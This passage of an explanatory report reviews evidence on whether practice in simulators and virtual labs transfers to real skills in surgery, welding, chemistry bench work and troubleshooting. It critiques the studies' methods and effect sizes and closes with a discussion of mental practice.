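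A larger German trial used medical students, who had much less surgical experience than residents. *Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency*, a systematic review, compares 40 students who had practised on box trainers and a virtual simulator with 20 who had no training. On a gallbladder from a dead pig, the trained students scored 40.2 on a standard rating of surgical technique and the untrained students 37.1. The difference is about a third of the spread between individuals, too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. On a second rating the groups were almost equal. The trained students were faster and made fewer, shorter movements. Simulators measure speed and movement directly, so a learner who practises against those measures may improve on them without getting much better ratings from an experienced surgeon.

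Physical practice also worked better than virtual practice in a 2008 trial included in *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training*. Students learned to put a drip into a vein on either a mannequin or a virtual simulator, and the mannequin group did better when they did it on living people.

*Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology*, another systematic review, reports conflicting evidence on whether a good simulator score predicts good surgery. Kim and colleagues found that performance on a robotic simulator predicted how well surgeons joined the bladder to the urethra during real prostate operations. Alwaal and colleagues found no significant correlation between scores on a keyhole simulator and results when people operated on pigs' kidneys. A high score is therefore not reliable evidence of surgical skill, even where the practice helped.

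In some specialties, few studies have tested trainees in the operating theatre. *Can Virtual Reality Simulation Trainers Provide Transferable Skills in Knee Arthroscopy?* (George, Poomalai and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on keyhole knee surgery published up to September 2024. It found only one study that tested trainees in the theatre, with partial gains. Results on cadavers were mixed. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* (Humm, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) pools randomised trials of gallbladder surgery, in which some of the final tests were on patients and others on pig tissue.

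Even large recent trials can leave the question open. In *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Reality on Orthopedic Trauma Skills Acquisition*, Chatterjee, Mohammad and Ghidinelli (2026) randomly assigned 123 orthopaedic residents in Malaysia to about half an hour of virtual practice either before or after they fixed nails into synthetic bones. None of the testing was on patients. Because every resident did the hands-on exercise, the trial can show whether virtual practice is a good warm-up for a workshop, which is useful to know when workshops are expensive, but not whether it could replace the workshop.

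### Welding with half the practice in virtual reality

A learner using a virtual welding trainer holds a dummy torch and wears a helmet with a screen inside. The computer draws the metal and the weld, can show guides for holding and moving the torch, and then scores the result. This is much closer to real handwork than using a program with a mouse, because the learner's arm moves roughly as it will in real welding.

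In 2011, engineers at Iowa State University reported a trial in which simulator training replaced some real welding practice. They recruited 22 adults with an average age in the forties, screened them so that only four had any welding experience, and put two of those four in each group. Both groups trained for two weeks, with up to 80 hours available. One group had only conventional workshop lessons, while the other spent half its time in the workshop and half working in pairs on virtual trainers.

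For the final test, each learner made real welds on steel plate in four positions. A certified inspector examined the welds, and an independent laboratory tested the strength of those that passed. Two of the four welds were fillet welds, which join plates at an angle, and two were groove welds, which join them edge to edge. The table lists them from easiest to hardest.

| Type of weld | Passed after conventional training | Passed after half-virtual training |
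|---|---|---|
| Horizontal fillet | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Flat groove | 6 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Vertical fillet | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Vertical groove | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

The half-virtual group did better on every weld and needed less training, averaging about 12 hours per weld instead of nearly 15. With 11 people in each group, chance could explain the gap on any single weld. The advantage was smallest on the hardest weld, where only one more person passed.

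The engineers reported transfer effectiveness ratios of up to 5.68, which would be very high for flight training. But they calculated them differently, dividing the percentage improvement in the pass rate by the hours of training. If half of the group's 12 hours were virtual, its members had about 6 real hours instead of nearly 15, which gives a ratio of about 1.5 on the usual calculation. That is similar to the best figure from the Illinois flight trials.

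The amount of metal used gives another estimate of how much real practice remained. The half-virtual group welded 260 real plates, about a quarter fewer than the conventional group's 351, and used about 40 per cent less electrode, the metal rod that melts into the joint. Counting virtual plates, the half-virtual group did far more welding overall, with 550 flat plates to the conventional group's 288. Nobody has to cut, position or pay for a virtual plate, so learners could abandon a bad weld and start again. In the workshop, people tended to carry on with a weld that had started badly to avoid wasting the plate.

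Some of the half-virtual group's advantage may not have come from the simulator. The group trained a week after the conventional group finished, with the same instructor, who may have got better at teaching the course. Pairs at the virtual trainers also spent 32 per cent of their virtual time discussing the task, often with the partner reading out the machine's score or giving directions, compared with 10 per cent of the conventional group's time in shared booths. A workshop where learners watched and coached each other might have closed part of the gap. The finding that people could weld as well with much less real practice still stands, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the virtual reality.

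### Welding with no real practice

The same group then tested directly whether virtual training could replace real practice. *Full Virtual Reality vs. Integrated Virtual Reality Training in Welding* (McLaurin, Zhong and Watts, 2013) compared training entirely in virtual reality with the mixture of virtual and real practice. The two groups of trainees were almost indistinguishable on welds of low and medium difficulty. On the most difficult welds, the all-virtual group did worse, and McLaurin and colleagues concluded that the simulator was no longer sufficient by itself.

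The result on the easier welds matters as much as the failure on the hard ones. If the mixed group in the second study was as good as the one in the first, then people who had never struck a real arc could do some real welds about as well as people who had trained conventionally. For those simple welds, virtual rehearsal would have replaced hands-on practice. Polanyi would surely have called this skill tacit, because a welder who holds a steady pool of metal can't list everything her hand is doing.

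It is less clear why the all-virtual group fell behind on the hardest welds. The obvious explanation is that they never practiced on real metal, but they may also have had no teacher. When the engineers announced the study in 2011, they planned to have the instructor supervise the tests but not teach. If they kept to that plan, the lack of either real metal or teaching might have mattered more on a difficult weld. Welders in both groups who chose certain visual guides at certain stages of training also did better, so some people may have failed because they used the simulator badly.

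In the 2011 trial, most people with two weeks of conventional training also failed the hardest weld. A learner who failed it after all-virtual training might have failed after an equally short workshop course, so it is fair to conclude that virtual practice alone was worse than a mixture of virtual and hands-on practice, but not that it taught nothing about difficult welds.

Wells and Miller (2020), in *The Effect of Virtual Reality Technology on Welding Skill Performance*, tested replacement on a larger scale but over a much shorter period. They randomly assigned 101 Iowa State students with varying previous experience to one hour of training that was all real welding, all virtual, real then virtual, or virtual then real. Each student then made a real horizontal fillet weld, the easy position that everyone in the half-virtual group had passed in 2011, though with a different welding process.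 Certified inspectors marked the welds by eye out of 100, and the four groups' scores did not differ significantly.

This fits the finding that virtual practice can replace real practice on easy welds, but adds only a little support. An hour that included instruction and a demonstration may be too short for any type of practice to make much difference. Every group practised, so the trial cannot show how well students would have welded with the demonstration alone. Unlike the laboratory in 2011, the inspectors did not test the strength of the welds. Wells and Miller recommended repeating the study.

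Welding schools use virtual reality mainly as preparation. Alhajri's *Blending Realities* (2025), a study of 28 apprentices in the United Arab Emirates, recommends virtual practice as a stage before live welding. The study is qualitative, so its report of better performance and less wasted material is weaker evidence than a trial. Lincoln Electric, which makes the trainer that the Iowa engineers used in 2011, similarly predicts in *Virtually Unlimited*, an August 2026 American Welding Society article, that real arc welding will always be part of training. The company sells both simulators and real welding equipment, so it has a financial interest in live welding, but it also has a reason to claim more for its simulators if it thought it could.

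### Shorter practice or no practice?

The trials show that simulator practice reduces the real practice people need for skilled work with the hands, but not that it can replace real practice in general. The 2011 welding trial is the clearest evidence of a reduction, because the learners started with almost no skill, gave up a measurable amount of real practice and took a real test. Larsen's trial also suggests a reduction for surgery, although it estimates the operations saved from a score. Some evidence supports replacing real practice for easy welds, but replacement failed on hard ones.

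In surgery, replacement is mostly untested, since no hospital would let someone operate on a patient after practising only on a computer. Trainee surgeons who do well on a simulator still operate under supervision for years. The lack of surgeons trained only by virtual practice therefore doesn't prove that such training could never be enough. The trials with good results in the operating theatre didn't test this, because their residents already had experience and continued their ordinary training.

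The size of the reduction also depends on whether learners can do any real practice. A welding student can do half her hours on a virtual trainer and use the workshop to correct whatever the trainer got wrong or left out. Someone learning a task too dangerous to practise at all can't do that, so the relevant comparison is the group that trained only virtually. That group, which still had a torch-shaped tool to hold, did well on simple welds but worse on difficult ones.

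## Can a virtual laboratory teach bench technique?

A virtual laboratory is a program in which learners carry out an experiment on a screen or in a headset instead of at a bench. Schools and universities use these programs mainly because real laboratories are expensive and crowded. They are the closest thing in ordinary teaching to learning wet-lab work by virtual rehearsal. The programs differ a lot in how much of the handwork they include, but most students hold a mouse, whereas even the welders who trained entirely in virtual reality held a dummy torch.

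### What the learner does

The simplest virtual laboratories run in a browser. PhET, a University of Colorado Boulder project, offers free simulations in which a student dips virtual litmus paper into a solution, or raises the concentration and sees the acidity change. The company Labster sets its experiments inside stories. In one, the student tracks down the bacterium behind a case of food poisoning, and the program immediately shows her a result that would take two days to grow in a real laboratory.

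Headset versions include more of the movement. *Sequencing Immersive Virtual Reality and Physical Laboratory Work for Titration Training* (Chalupny, 2025) describes one for titration, a standard classroom method in which students add one solution to another until a colour change lets them calculate a concentration. The student stands at a virtual copy of a laboratory workspace and picks up glassware with hand controllers. She can first look around and watch tutorial videos for as long as she likes. Then she follows written instructions step by step, with a yellow outline or arrow marking the object she needs and a sound confirming each success. Finally, she repeats the whole procedure with a new solution and no help.

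In *Titration Experiment*, Amador, Liu and colleagues added a physical burette, the long tube with a tap that releases the solution, so that students could feel the equipment while wearing a headset. Without something like that, a virtual laboratory can have good functional fidelity but very little physical fidelity. The solution changes colour when it should, but the student doesn't learn by feel how far to turn the tap.

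*Virtual Laboratory versus Traditional Laboratory* (Hawkins, 2013) notes that the designers of Virtual ChemLab did not expect the program to teach technique and left out some practical details for that reason.

### Studies that tested students on paper

Researchers can test what students know, mark their worksheets or reports, or assess what they do at a real bench. Most have tested knowledge, because a multiple-choice quiz is cheap and a hundred people can take it at once.

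In Chalupny's study, 91 first-semester life-science students at a Swiss university of applied sciences did a titration both in virtual reality and in a real laboratory in October 2024. Some started with the headset and others with the laboratory. All took the same 13-question test before, between and after the sessions. The average score rose from 39.0 out of 52 to 41.6 after one session and to 42.1 after both. Neither the type of session nor the order made a significant difference.

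Chalupny concludes that virtual reality can be "pedagogically equivalent" to the traditional laboratory, which is roughly right for this test. Scores were about half a point lower after the headset than after the traditional laboratory, and the data are compatible with anything from one point lower to no difference. But one point is a large share of a gain of only 2.7 points. Some of that gain may also have come from taking the same test twice, and the study can't rule this out because every student did a titration between the first two tests.

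The written test covered which equipment a titration needs, the order of the steps, why a student should rinse the burette, and how to calculate the result. A student can know all of this and still overshoot the colour change every time. The students recorded volumes and worked out a concentration in both settings, so Chalupny could have compared how accurate their real titrations were after each kind of training. The analysis covers only the written test, which Chalupny accepts may have missed gains in practical skill.

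Chalupny also suspects a ceiling effect, because students scored 75 per cent at the start and had little room to improve. This is uncertain because students earned a point for every option they correctly ticked or left blank. Random ticking would therefore score about 50 per cent, and 75 per cent is halfway between that and full marks. A bigger problem may be that the questions did not consistently measure one thing. The usual index of consistency was 0.49 at the first sitting, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers generally want.

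*Virtual and hands-on laboratory environments in the chemistry classroom* (Marino, 2026) compared hands-on and virtual experiments among 70 students, mostly in their first year, on a chemistry course for nursing and other health subjects. Over four weeks, the students covered density, acids and bases, molecular models and solubility. Each week one group did the experiment by hand while the other used a PhET simulation, and then they swapped. Overall, the two kinds of session produced similar gains on a ten-question quiz.

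Marino's main finding was that students who scored well on a general chemistry exam at the start of the course did significantly better after virtual sessions than after hands-on ones, while weaker students did about equally well after either. Marino had predicted that weaker students would do better with real equipment, on the theory that beginners have little working memory to spare and a simulation leaves them with too much to work out at once. If the finding about stronger students holds, virtual laboratories might widen the gap between strong and weak students.

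This finding is shaky, though. In Marino's own averages, the stronger students gained 3.38 points from hands-on sessions and 3.16 from virtual ones, which is the opposite direction. Their final quiz scores were nearly the same, at 7.95 and 8.09 out of 10, and high enough that the quizzes had limited room to separate good students from very good ones.

Marino's study has almost no bearing on technique. Marino left laboratory equipment and technique out of the quizzes because the virtual sessions did not formally cover them. The question sheets ask students, for example, to convert centimetres to metres and to calculate a density from a mass and a volume. In the week on molecular models, the hands-on group joined balls with wooden sticks and the virtual group joined atoms on a screen, so even the hands-on group did little bench work that week.

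### A practical skills test without the practical

Okunuga, Ojo and Okafor (2022), in *Impact of Virtual Chemistry Lab Software (VCLS) and Gender*, set out to measure practical skill directly in Lagos. The question is pressing in Nigeria because many schools have poorly equipped laboratories or none, and their pupils may get their first practical classes a few weeks before the final exam. The researchers compared 104 pupils who learned titration on virtual laboratory software with 62 who learned it in conventional lessons. On a "practical skills" test, the virtual group averaged 11.50 out of 15 and the conventional group 11.95, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that pupils acquire practical skills just as well from the software.

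The test had 15 items, which the researchers marked right or wrong. The paper does not describe anyone watching pupils handle glassware or checking whether their titrations were accurate, so it is safer to read the result as being about knowledge of practical work.

The groups are also hard to compare. Okunuga and colleagues picked three schools because they had working laboratories and three because they had computers, and gave each school the kind of lesson it was equipped for. The effect of the teaching method therefore can't be separated from the effect of any differences between the schools in teachers, intake or money. The paper reports no scores from before the lessons, which might have shown how much the pupils differed at the start. There was no group without either kind of lesson, although in many of the schools the researchers were worried about, the realistic alternative to a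 virtual laboratory is no laboratory.

### Marking the worksheet

A worksheet or report looks closer to practical work, since the student has to do the experiment to fill it in. *Acquisition of experimental chemistry skills with the use of virtual laboratory simulations* (Allen-Baume, 2025) compared students who did a titration in person with students who did it in a Labster simulation, and found comparable worksheet scores. Students who had only worked online were less confident that they could do a real titration.

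In a real laboratory, a student with poor technique gets a wrong reading, and a marker who knows the right answer can see the error on her worksheet. In a simulation, the software may supply clean readings however clumsy the student is, so the worksheet then shows mainly whether she can do the calculation. Students in the two settings can therefore get the same marks for showing different skills.

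### What happened at a real bench

In 2011, Hawkins compared hands-on and simulated laboratory work in a general chemistry course at a university in the southern United States. Some laboratory sections built simple batteries by hand, while others watched and operated batteries in web simulations from Iowa State University. Two weeks later, 169 students took a written test, and nearly all of them then had to build a working battery from a set of parts.

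The two groups scored almost the same on the written test. Out of 28, the virtual group averaged 16.84 and the hands-on group 17.03, and both had started between 9 and 10. On the real task, the hands-on group scored 3.14 out of 5 and the virtual group 2.71. Neither difference was significant, but when Hawkins compared each part of the task, there was one large gap, in the use of the salt bridge, a soaked strip of paper or a filled tube that completes the circuit between the battery's two halves. In the hands-on group, 91 per cent used it correctly, compared with 67 per cent in the virtual group.

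Hawkins convincingly attributes the gap to the simulation, which put the salt bridge in place automatically, so students never had to think about it. The hands-on group had to position the bridge themselves and also measured what happened without it. The gap has nothing to do with touch or dexterity, and programmers could fix its cause. Hawkins suggests that requiring students to place the bridge might close it. The example shows how a simulation can do part of the learner's job without anyone noticing, and how a total score can hide this.

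Hands-on practice with poor equipment can also produce negative transfer. When students used the voltmeter, 34 per cent of the hands-on group put its leads into the liquid instead of only on the metal, compared with 15 per cent of the virtual group. The metal pieces in the hands-on group's original session had been so small that students could not attach the leads any other way, and many apparently concluded that this was the correct method.

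The written scores in this study also depended on who taught a student's lectures, while the scores on the real task did not. This suggests that the two tests measured different things, and that the written one mostly measured what students had learned in lectures. Hawkins adds that building a battery doesn't require much technique. About half of the students on the course agreed to take part, and they may not have been typical.

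### Finished work, judged blind

The best-controlled comparison comes from the University of Glasgow. In *Virtual Simulations as Preparation for Lab Exercises*, Makransky, Thisgaard and Gadegaard (2016) randomly assigned 189 microbiology students to two groups to prepare for a laboratory class. One group watched a tutor demonstrate how to spread bacteria on a plate so that separate colonies grow. The other used Labster's food-poisoning simulation at home. Both groups then did the task in a real laboratory with the same written instructions, and a tutor marked the plates without knowing how each student had prepared.

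The simulation group averaged 3.26 out of 5 and the demonstration group 3.33. The study was probably large enough to detect a gap of more than half a mark, but could have missed a smaller one. The simulation group was arguably at a disadvantage, because some of its students had used the program several days earlier, while the demonstration group went straight to the bench. On the other hand, the simulation took a median of 56 minutes, compared with the usual 15 to 20 for the tutorial it replaced.

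This trial is evidence that virtual preparation carries over to bench work, but the comparison group limits what it proves. Because neither group had done the task before, the trial shows that practising on a screen was as good as watching someone, not that it was as good as practising for real. No group received only the instruction sheet, so the sheet may explain most of both groups' performance. Makransky and colleagues describe the exercise as fairly simple, and the tutor marked the plates, not the handling that produced them.

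*Glassware Heroes* (2024) counted mistakes directly. First-year students learned to assemble a standard set of glassware from a virtual reality game, an online game or a video, and then assembled it for real. The virtual reality group averaged 0.2 mistakes, fewer than either of the other groups and statistically indistinguishable from experts. The researchers credit the game's realism and the use of movement to learn the procedure. Again, none of the students had practised with real glass beforehand, and a count of assembly mistakes would not show whether they worked slowly or used too much force.

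Busch (2021), in *Virtual reality may replace real-life training*, reports a similar pattern among people learning laboratory tasks at a company. Virtual reality training prepared them better than manuals did, and almost as well as training from a colleague. The researchers said simulations still had to incorporate the physical feel of the tasks, among other things.

| Study | What the researchers scored | Comparison group | Result |
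|---|---|---|---|
| Chalupny | Written knowledge | Real titration | No significant difference |
| Marino | Written knowledge | Real experiments | No significant difference overall |
| Okunuga and colleagues | Right-or-wrong items on practical work | Conventional lessons | 11.50 virtual, 11.95 conventional (of 15) |
| Allen-Baume | Worksheets | Real titration | Comparable scores |
| Hawkins | Written knowledge | Real experiment | 16.84 virtual, 17.03 hands-on (of 28) |
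| Hawkins | Building a real battery | Real experiment | 2.71 virtual, 3.14 hands-on (of 5) |
| Makransky and colleagues | Finished work from a real bench | Live demonstration | 3.26 virtual, 3.33 demonstration (of 5) |
| *Glassware Heroes* | Mistakes in a real assembly | Online game or video | Fewest mistakes in virtual reality |

### What "no difference" can mean

Equal scores on a written test are weak evidence about technique, partly because very different kinds of teaching can produce them. *Motivational and Cognitive Benefits of Training in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2019) tested 105 engineering students who had learned laboratory safety from a headset, a desktop simulation or a printed manual. The three groups did equally well on a multiple-choice test straight afterwards, but few teachers would conclude that the manual teaches practical laboratory work as well as the simulators. The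 researchers separately tested what students actually did, as Hawkins had, because a quiz cannot replace such tests.

Pooled results also suggest that virtual teaching works better for facts than for procedures. Marino cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Merchant and colleagues in which the effect of virtual teaching was 0.68 for factual learning and 0.25 for procedures.

Another reason to be wary of "no significant difference" is that several of these results lean the same way. In Switzerland, Lagos and Tennessee, the students who had worked with real equipment did slightly better, and each time a gap that large would arise by chance between 7 and 9 per cent of the time. In Lagos and in Hawkins's battery task, the gap was a little over a quarter of the usual spread between students. Studies of that size would miss a true difference this large more often than not. Marino's figures point both ways,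 and the Lagos gap could come from differences between the schools. Still, these results fit a small advantage for real practice at least as well as they fit no difference.

None of this proves that virtual laboratories fail to teach technique. In the few studies that assessed real work afterwards, people who prepared virtually mostly did reasonably well, but the tasks were short and easy. The Swiss students had about three hours in total, the Glasgow students made a single plate, and Hawkins's students had one laboratory session. Touch and timing usually take a lot of repetition, so an hour or two of practice may leave both groups with very little of either skill, in which case their scores will be close whichever method is better. Wells and Miller's one-hour welding trial had the same weakness.

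The settings also made the work easier. The Swiss students found everything they needed on the bench, had printed instructions for each step and could ask an instructor for help. Some pairs also got more help than others while using the headset, which Chalupny lists as a limitation. The Glasgow students had no further teaching at the bench, but they were in a teaching laboratory and worked from a sheet written for that exercise. These results show what students can do when somebody else has already chosen the equipment, prepared the materials and made sure the procedure works.

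### Preparation, with real practice to follow

Most of the researchers who ran these studies recommend virtual laboratories as preparation. Students can make mistakes without breaking anything, repeat steps they would do only once in class, and arrive at the bench knowing what comes next. Makransky and colleagues estimate that the simulation could have saved four to five hours of staff time in their course, because tutors would not have to repeat the same demonstration for every small group. They also argue that students who already know the basics can concentrate on the experiment.

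Adding a virtual session sometimes brings only a small measured benefit. In *The role of virtual laboratories in advancing student learning on acid–base equilibrium*, Tadesse (2025) studied 66 pupils in Addis Ababa, some of whom used simulations before their real experiments while the others went straight to the bench. The simulation group did better on written tests, but the effect size was only 0.16. Confidence may improve more than skill. In *Evaluating the creation and use of digital twin chemistry laboratory* (2026), 75 per cent of 40 first-year students said that a virtual copy of their teaching laboratory had made them more confident, but the researchers warned against treating this as evidence of skill.

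Even researchers who found similar results do not recommend replacing the real laboratory. In *Can a virtual microbiology simulation be as effective as the traditional Wetlab*, pharmacy students learned about as much from a simulation as from a real laboratory class, but the researchers thought the evidence was not enough to drop the real class and suggested using the simulation before it. Makransky and colleagues also advise against replacement, arguing that a simulation cannot provide the physical sensations of the laboratory.

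In these courses, as in welding schools, students do supervised work with real equipment after the virtual session. Hawkins's students who forgot the salt bridge would have discovered the mistake in their first real session, when the battery failed to work. Researchers have measured the benefit of virtual preparation for people who are about to get a real session, so their results can't be used to estimate what someone could do without one.

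Accrediting bodies, much like aviation regulators for private pilots, require a minimum amount of hands-on training. By 2013, according to Hawkins, the American Chemical Society required 400 hours of hands-on laboratory work for the chemistry degrees it approves, and the College Board, which runs Advanced Placement courses in American high schools, required 16 hands-on experiments in chemistry. The 400 hours did not include general chemistry, the introductory course with the largest classes, where universities could save the most by moving lab work onto a screen.

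## Which parts of a skill resist simulation, and why?

Most skills are made up of smaller ones, and a simulator can teach some of these well and others hardly at all. Hawkins's students could build a real battery after a web simulation, but many mishandled the salt bridge. The table uses the example of someone who learned to bake bread entirely in a virtual kitchen, and sorts the skills she would need by how well the evidence suggests they would carry over to a real one.

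| Part of the skill | Example from baking | How well practice on a simulator carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Letting the dough rise before it goes in the oven | Usually well |
| Decisions under known rules | Working out which part of a broken mixer to check first | Usually well |
| Recognising familiar hazards | Spotting a cloth too close to the burner | Fairly well, on limited evidence |
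| Touch and force | Kneading | In part, and unreliably |
| Judging variable materials | Telling that this bag of flour needs more water than the last | Probably poorly, with few direct tests |
| Noticing failures nobody programmed | Realising that the oven runs hotter than its dial shows | Probably poorly, mainly because of how simulators work |
| Acting under real fear | Dealing with a fire in the oven | Largely unknown |

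This sorting is rough because it combines results from different fields. It also doesn't match the division between mental and physical skills. Judging flour and noticing a faulty oven depend mostly on attention and experience, while some physical skills do carry over, as with the easy welds and the simulator-trained surgeons. "Usually well" also doesn't mean perfectly, since pooled results for virtual teaching were better for facts than for procedures.

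### What the software leaves out

*Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* (Levac, Huber and Sternad, 2019) reviews 46 studies of how people learn movements in virtual environments, with a view to helping patients recover from strokes and other conditions. It explains that a programmer has to turn a real task into a mathematical model before anyone can practise it on a screen, and that the model keeps only the variables of interest. A virtual ball, for example, can fly without air resistance or sideways forces. This helps researchers because nothing uncontrolled disturbs their measurements, but it means learners practise with a ball that moves more predictably than a real one.

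In the same way, a virtual oven holds the temperature on its dial unless somebody has programmed a faulty thermostat. A baker can practise coping with a programmed fault as often as she likes. Real ovens also develop faults that no programmer thought of, and she will never encounter those in the simulation, however good the graphics are.

This argument is mostly about how simulators work, and there is little direct evidence for it. The closest thing to a test comes from Hawkins's simulation, which added the salt bridge automatically. This gap became apparent only when students worked with real parts.

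Levac and colleagues also explain why real movements are hard to model. Someone hammering a nail can bend her arm and swing the hammer in countless ways and still hit the nail. Part of becoming skilled is finding the movements that still work despite small mistakes. In one set of experiments, people threw a virtual ball, tethered to a post, at a target on the far side. They became steadier with practice, but that was not the main reason they improved. The researchers also measured how far people shifted towards throws where an error in timing or speed mattered less.

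How much error a throw tolerates depends on the physics, so if the software's physics differ from the real world's, a learner may settle on a technique that tolerates error on screen but not in reality. The same problem could affect anyone who works with materials that vary. A baker who has practised on only one virtual dough has had no reason to find a way of kneading that also works on a wetter one.

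### Touch

Levac and colleagues consider the lack of touch a critical difference between virtual and real practice. Several of the studies they reviewed used a simple timing task in which people intercepted a falling object on a screen. In the real version they pressed a key, and in the virtual version they moved a hand in front of a webcam, touching nothing. Practice with the webcam didn't improve performance with the key among teenagers with cerebral palsy, older adults or healthy people. The researchers suspected that people using the webcam had to rely on vision alone, and so learned a different link between seeing and moving.

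In one study, people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, did carry the timing skill over, but in another, people with the same disease did not carry over a reaching task. Levac and colleagues call the overall evidence inconclusive and note that many of the studies were small and gave people little practice.

Adding touch seems to help. In *Towards functional robotic training*, participants who trained with a device that let them feel the forces from a virtual object carried over more of the skill to a new task than those who trained without it. The device let its users practise compensating for forces that the others could only see.

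But missing touch can't fully explain why some skills resist simulation. In one experiment, healthy young adults learned to pinch with the right force in the right sequence, using either a headset or an ordinary display. The finger movements were the same in both settings, but the headset group got worse when they switched to the ordinary display, so what they had learned depended partly on what they saw.

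Bodily skills can also carry over in part. *Locomotor skill acquisition in virtual reality shows sustained transfer* reports an experiment in which people wearing headsets on a treadmill learned to clear obstacles without lifting their feet more than necessary. They kept about a third of the improvement when they walked on solid ground. That is useful to a patient relearning to walk who will go on practising, but much less useful to someone who must get the movement right the first time.

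### Habits that suit the simulator

A learner adapts to whatever the simulator rewards. Korteling, Oprins and Kallen warn in *Measurement of Effectiveness for Training Simulations* that what people learn this way may not be relevant to the job. In the worst case, the result is negative transfer, where the training makes people perform worse on the job.

Levac and colleagues give several examples of how this might happen. Handheld game controllers allow what they call "cheating", because a player can often score with a movement quite unlike the real one. Some virtual tools can move in too few ways, such as an object that the learner can hold but not turn, and others can move in too many. In one study, children practised reaching for a target in either a virtual or a real setting. The virtual target required less precision, and the children who trained on it could not transfer their performance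 to the real one.

People can get the same scores but learn in different ways. In another experiment, people had to adjust their movements after researchers distorted their view. Those wearing headsets adapted as quickly as those using ordinary equipment, but relied more on conscious strategies.

Safety can also shape habits. Levac and colleagues suggest that people may explore more and take more risks in a virtual environment because nothing bad can happen there. Exploration is good for beginners, and the virtual welding trainers appealed partly because learners could abandon a bad weld without consequence. But someone who always starts again gets little practice at rescuing work that has begun to go wrong.

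A simulation can also help by deliberately differing from reality. In an experiment on bouncing a virtual ball on a racket, researchers slightly delayed the racket's speed at the moment of contact, which nudged participants towards a stable rhythm that needs few corrections. Participants found this rhythm sooner than the control group and kept it after the researchers removed the delay. The test was virtual, so it doesn't show that they would keep the rhythm with a real racket.

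### Does more realism help?

In medicine, there is little good evidence that closing the gaps between the simulator and the real task reduces these failures, though buyers of expensive simulators generally assume that it does. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators with simpler ones for training in listening to the heart and lungs, surgical technique, and managing crises such as a cardiac arrest. Training on either kind consistently beat no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the high-fidelity simulators, and the average difference was 1 to 2 per cent.

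This is good evidence for buying the cheaper simulator, but it doesn't show whether either one can replace practice on real patients. It also doesn't show which features matter, since a cheap model may keep the one that does.

Research on troubleshooting, or finding the faulty part in a broken system, offers more support for realism. Doozandeh and Hedayati (2022), in *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals*, pooled 25 studies with 57 experiments and 1,481 people, covering systems from military radios to a household toilet cistern. They graded both the simulators' surface realism and the transfer of training as low, medium or high.

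| Realism of the simulator | Experiments | Experiments with high transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 |
| Medium | 27 | 13 |
| High | 22 | 17 |

The relationship between simulator realism and skill transfer is statistically significant, and the results support realism more strongly than the paper's summary does. Doozandeh and Hedayati write that moderately realistic simulators produced the highest transfer overall, especially for beginners. But among the experiments they list with beginners, 10 of the 14 that used highly realistic simulators had high transfer, compared with 7 of the 14 that used moderately realistic ones.

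The table calls for some caution because many studies gave no usable figures, so some of the grades for transfer rest on the original researchers' descriptions of their results. Where Doozandeh and Hedayati could calculate an effect size, the advantage of high over medium realism was 1.51, which is very large. It fell to 0.39 when they adjusted for studies that had probably gone unpublished, and an effect that size could easily be zero. When they split the trainees by experience, realism made a significant difference only for the most experienced, a group with just eight experiments.

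Doozandeh and Hedayati suggest that realistic detail may distract beginners, but in the study they use as an example, they graded transfer as best among the people who trained on the elaborate simulator. It had a fan, a water pump, lights and a television monitor, while simpler versions showed only whether a part was on or off. Distraction may still be a problem elsewhere. *Simulation-based education in urology* warns that too much realism can overload a novice who is learning one simple task.

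Some crude simulators work surprisingly well. In 1981, trainees with some technical background practised on abstract diagrams, in which shapes stood for components and arrows for connections. Doozandeh and Hedayati rate the transfer from this practice to faults in real engines as high. Much of the skill in troubleshooting is choosing what to test next, and trainees can practise that on a diagram as well as on a photograph.

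It might therefore be better to ask which properties the task depends on than how realistic the simulator is. Doctors learning to guide a needle into a blood vessel with ultrasound sometimes practise on a chicken breast. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* observes that it looks and feels nothing like a patient but has the physical properties the exercise needs. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* proposes abandoning the word "fidelity" and talking separately about physical resemblance and how well the simulator's functions match the task. That makes sense for comparing two existing simulators, but it is harder to apply when designing one, because the designer has to know what the skill depends on before deciding what to leave out, and skilled people often can't say.

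### Rehearsal without any equipment

Mental practice, or going through a task in one's head without moving, uses no simulator, so whatever it teaches can't depend on touch or anything else outside the learner. Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994), in *Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance*, pooled earlier experiments and found that it improves performance. The average effect was 0.53, compared with 0.78 for physical practice, according to *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning*. On these figures, imagining a task gives about two-thirds of the benefit of doing it.

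The 1994 estimate is probably too high. Toth, McNeill and colleagues (2020), in *Does mental practice still enhance performance*, repeated the analysis with 37 studies published since 1995. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found a correlation of 0.131 between mental practice and performance. This corresponds to an effect size of about 0.26, half the 1994 figure. The benefit still looks real but small.

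The benefit of mental practice also depends on the task. In *What is Learned in Mental Practice of Motor Skills*, 60 male students learned one of two tasks that differed mainly in how much movement they involved. Some made twelve real attempts, while others made three real attempts and nine imagined ones. The two groups did equally well on the task with little movement, but mental practice was relatively less effective on the task with more movement, as predicted. This fits the upper and lower halves of the baking table, since learners can rehearse a sequence or a decision in their heads but can't learn how the dough feels that way.

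The learner's experience also matters. Driskell and colleagues suggested that mental rehearsal "may not be sufficient to guide performance" in novices, who have not yet formed even an approximate version of the skill. Unlike experts, novices have no memories of making a movement to draw on when they imagine it. Jiménez Díaz, Chaves Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Physical practice, mental practice or both*, cite several studies in which mental practice worked about as well as physical practice, but also one in which it did not help people without experience.

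The gains from mental practice, like those from simulators, can shrink outside the practised task. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* examined mental practice in medical and physiotherapy training and found an effect of 0.43 in tests soon after training. In the two studies that also tested transfer, the effect on transfer was 0.20, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

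### Feeling ready after watching

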